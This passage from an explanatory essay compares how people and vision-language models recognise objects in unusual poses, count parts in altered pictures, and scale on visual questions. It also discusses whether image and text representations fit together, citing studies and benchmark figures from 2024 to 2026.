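By 2021, networks had caught up with people mostly on tests that changed an image's texture, colour or sharpness. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rotated the object instead. They used computer models of 51 objects, shown without backgrounds. People and AI systems chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

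| Observer | Upright objects | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Bouchard cited the five networks' scores, but Gemini did nearly as well as people, which makes those scores much weaker evidence that AI generalises poorly. The test was also somewhat unfair to networks, since the researchers had chosen about half of the unusual poses because they fooled another network, EfficientNet. On the poses EfficientNet recognised, the best of the five networks scored 82%, while people were still almost perfect.

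People with only 40 milliseconds to look were about as accurate as the vision networks, but they made different mistakes. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, often because of a misleading detail. For example, all five labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs looked like matches. People were more likely to fail when the overall shape was ambiguous, as with a jellyfish that looked like a lampshade.

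Ollikka and colleagues think people need the extra time to gather more evidence, move their eyes or send signals back and forth within the brain. An ordinary vision network processes a picture once, however long it stays on the screen. Gemini may have done better because it could compare the picture with both names, but so could GPT-4o and Claude. Differences in training data could also explain the result. No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on the models of 2026, but one model had nearly closed the gap by 2024.

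### Three-legged chickens

Current models have more trouble with a familiar object that has the wrong number of parts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of animals, logos, flags and board games, for example by giving a chicken a third leg or an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to count the legs or stripes. All five answered perfectly on the unedited pictures. On the edited ones, which included some optical illusions, their accuracy averaged 17% overall and only 2% on the animals. About three-quarters of all their answers on the edited pictures would have been right for the normal version.

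Information about the extra leg was apparently available to the models. A simple classifier trained on representations from such models' vision networks distinguished normal from altered leg counts with 95% accuracy. The information seems to be lost, or overridden by prior knowledge, at a later stage. Removing the background raised the models' accuracy on the edited pictures from 17% to 38%, but instructions to check the answer or rely only on the image made little difference. GPT-5 and Grok 4 failed in similar ways.

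Newer models still had the problem in 2026. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, each checked by hand. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The best open model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, reached 64.6%.

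People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures use the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, so a single person would probably make more mistakes. When the models were wrong, they gave the normal number 77% of the time. If they were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers would have been more varied. They were also more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one.

Three of the researchers' attempts to reduce the errors each helped by only about four percentage points. They blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal or object harder to recognise. They warned the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts. They also let four of the models reason before answering. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, and both commercial models did worse than the best open ones.

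The problem varies with the kind of question. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the original pictures but only 15.1% of the altered ones. On pictures from industry, however, it did better after the alteration, scoring 85.1% compared with 72.6% before. A conflict with prior knowledge therefore does not always mislead a model.

*GestaltBench* (November 2026) suggests that models also struggle to combine scattered clues into a whole. On the same 60 pictures, GPT-5.5 scored 18%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30%, while two people averaged 67%. Two people are too few for a precise comparison. In the wider test, the models beat people on one of the twelve kinds of picture and fell far behind on another, so the overall gap depends on how many pictures of each kind are included.

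None of these tests included GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so we don't know whether the strongest models of late 2026 still miscount legs. Rapid progress on the ARC games suggests they may not, but those games don't involve photographs, so the progress may not carry over. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna ran mostly with reasoning switched off in the altered-count test, so their results may understate what they can do.

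### Questions that don't yield to size

If larger models were steadily solving such problems, one could simply wait. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested this in October with 26 open models from the Qwen and InternVL families, whose language networks had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about detailed photographs, at sizes from 224 pixels to 8K. To summarise the results, they fitted the formula

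*L* = *e*<sub>∞</sub> + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*R*<sup>β</sup>

where *L* is the share of wrong answers, *N* is the size of the language network, *R* is the number of pieces into which the model divides the image, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As *N* and *R* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but *e*<sub>∞</sub> stays. If *e*<sub>∞</sub> is 0.2, the formula predicts that even an unlimited model would get 20% of the questions wrong.

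The researchers then followed each question through each series of models, which gave 19,890 cases. In 30.7% of them, average accuracy across all model and image sizes was below 20%. In these cases, the probability the models assigned to the right answer rose by only 0.014 between the smallest and largest amounts of computing. In cases with average accuracy between 20% and 90%, that probability rose by 0.239.

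Difficulty depended more on the skill a question required than on the kind of scene. Larger models and images removed nearly all the predicted errors on most questions that involved reading text or identifying objects. The worst combination of skill and scene was reasoning about whole scenes in aerial and satellite pictures, for which the fitted *e*<sub>∞</sub> was 0.78.

These figures don't show that models would fail a third of visual questions however large they became. An average below 20% still allows some right answers, and some of the questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Zhao and colleagues tested only open models, from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 to Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, none of which is among today's strongest. *e*<sub>∞</sub> is an extrapolation for models built and trained in a certain way. Better training data or a better connection between the vision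 and language networks could lower it without making the models larger.

### Do pictures and words fit together?

The connection between the vision network and the language model may be the weak point. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, all sufficiently good models will develop equivalent representations, whether they learned from pictures or text. If this is right, converting a picture's representation into one a language model can use should get easier as both networks improve. Gideoni and colleagues, whose model failed to name a pizza when the image-text training had left pizzas out, argue that image and text representations will stay different because pictures and words contain different information.

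Their first test checks whether similar photographs have similar captions, as they would if the two kinds of representation had the same structure. They often do, but there are striking exceptions. For example, two photographs of small birds on branches had almost identical captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the photographs themselves had a similarity of −0.06. Across a large collection of captioned photographs, the typical mismatch between a vision model and a text model was about three times as large as the mismatch between two text models. CLIP's image and text networks, which OpenAI trained to match each other, did only slightly better.

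The second test uses analogies. In many text models, the difference between the representations of "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman":

*w*<sub>king</sub> − *w*<sub>queen</sub> = *w*<sub>man</sub> − *w*<sub>woman</sub>

If a linear function *T* turned each word's representation into that of the matching pictures, then

*T*(*w*<sub>king</sub>) − *T*(*w*<sub>queen</sub>) = *T*(*w*<sub>man</sub>) − *T*(*w*<sub>woman</sub>)

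so the analogy would have to hold for the pictures too. Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts and checked 15,455 analogies. For every text model, the correct fourth concept was among the ten closest matches more than 75% of the time. For every vision model, it was below 45%.

The argument has a gap, though, because analogies that hold for words but not for pictures rule out an exact linear translation from words to pictures, while a vision-language model needs to translate from pictures to words. Many of the analogies also involve countries and cities, which a few photographs can hardly represent. And an approximate or non-linear translation may be good enough for a model.

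Gideoni and colleagues also found that vision-language models fail less often on several simple tasks if their vision and language networks have more similar representations. This correlation fits their explanation, but better networks might have both more similar representations and fewer failures. Alzahrani and colleagues offer a different explanation for the miscounted legs. Models that gave the usual number gave less weight, known as "attention", to the parts of the input they were supposed to count. When the researchers increased that weight, the models relied less on the usual number. At least some of the information about the extra leg must therefore have survived the translation, but the models gave it too little weight.
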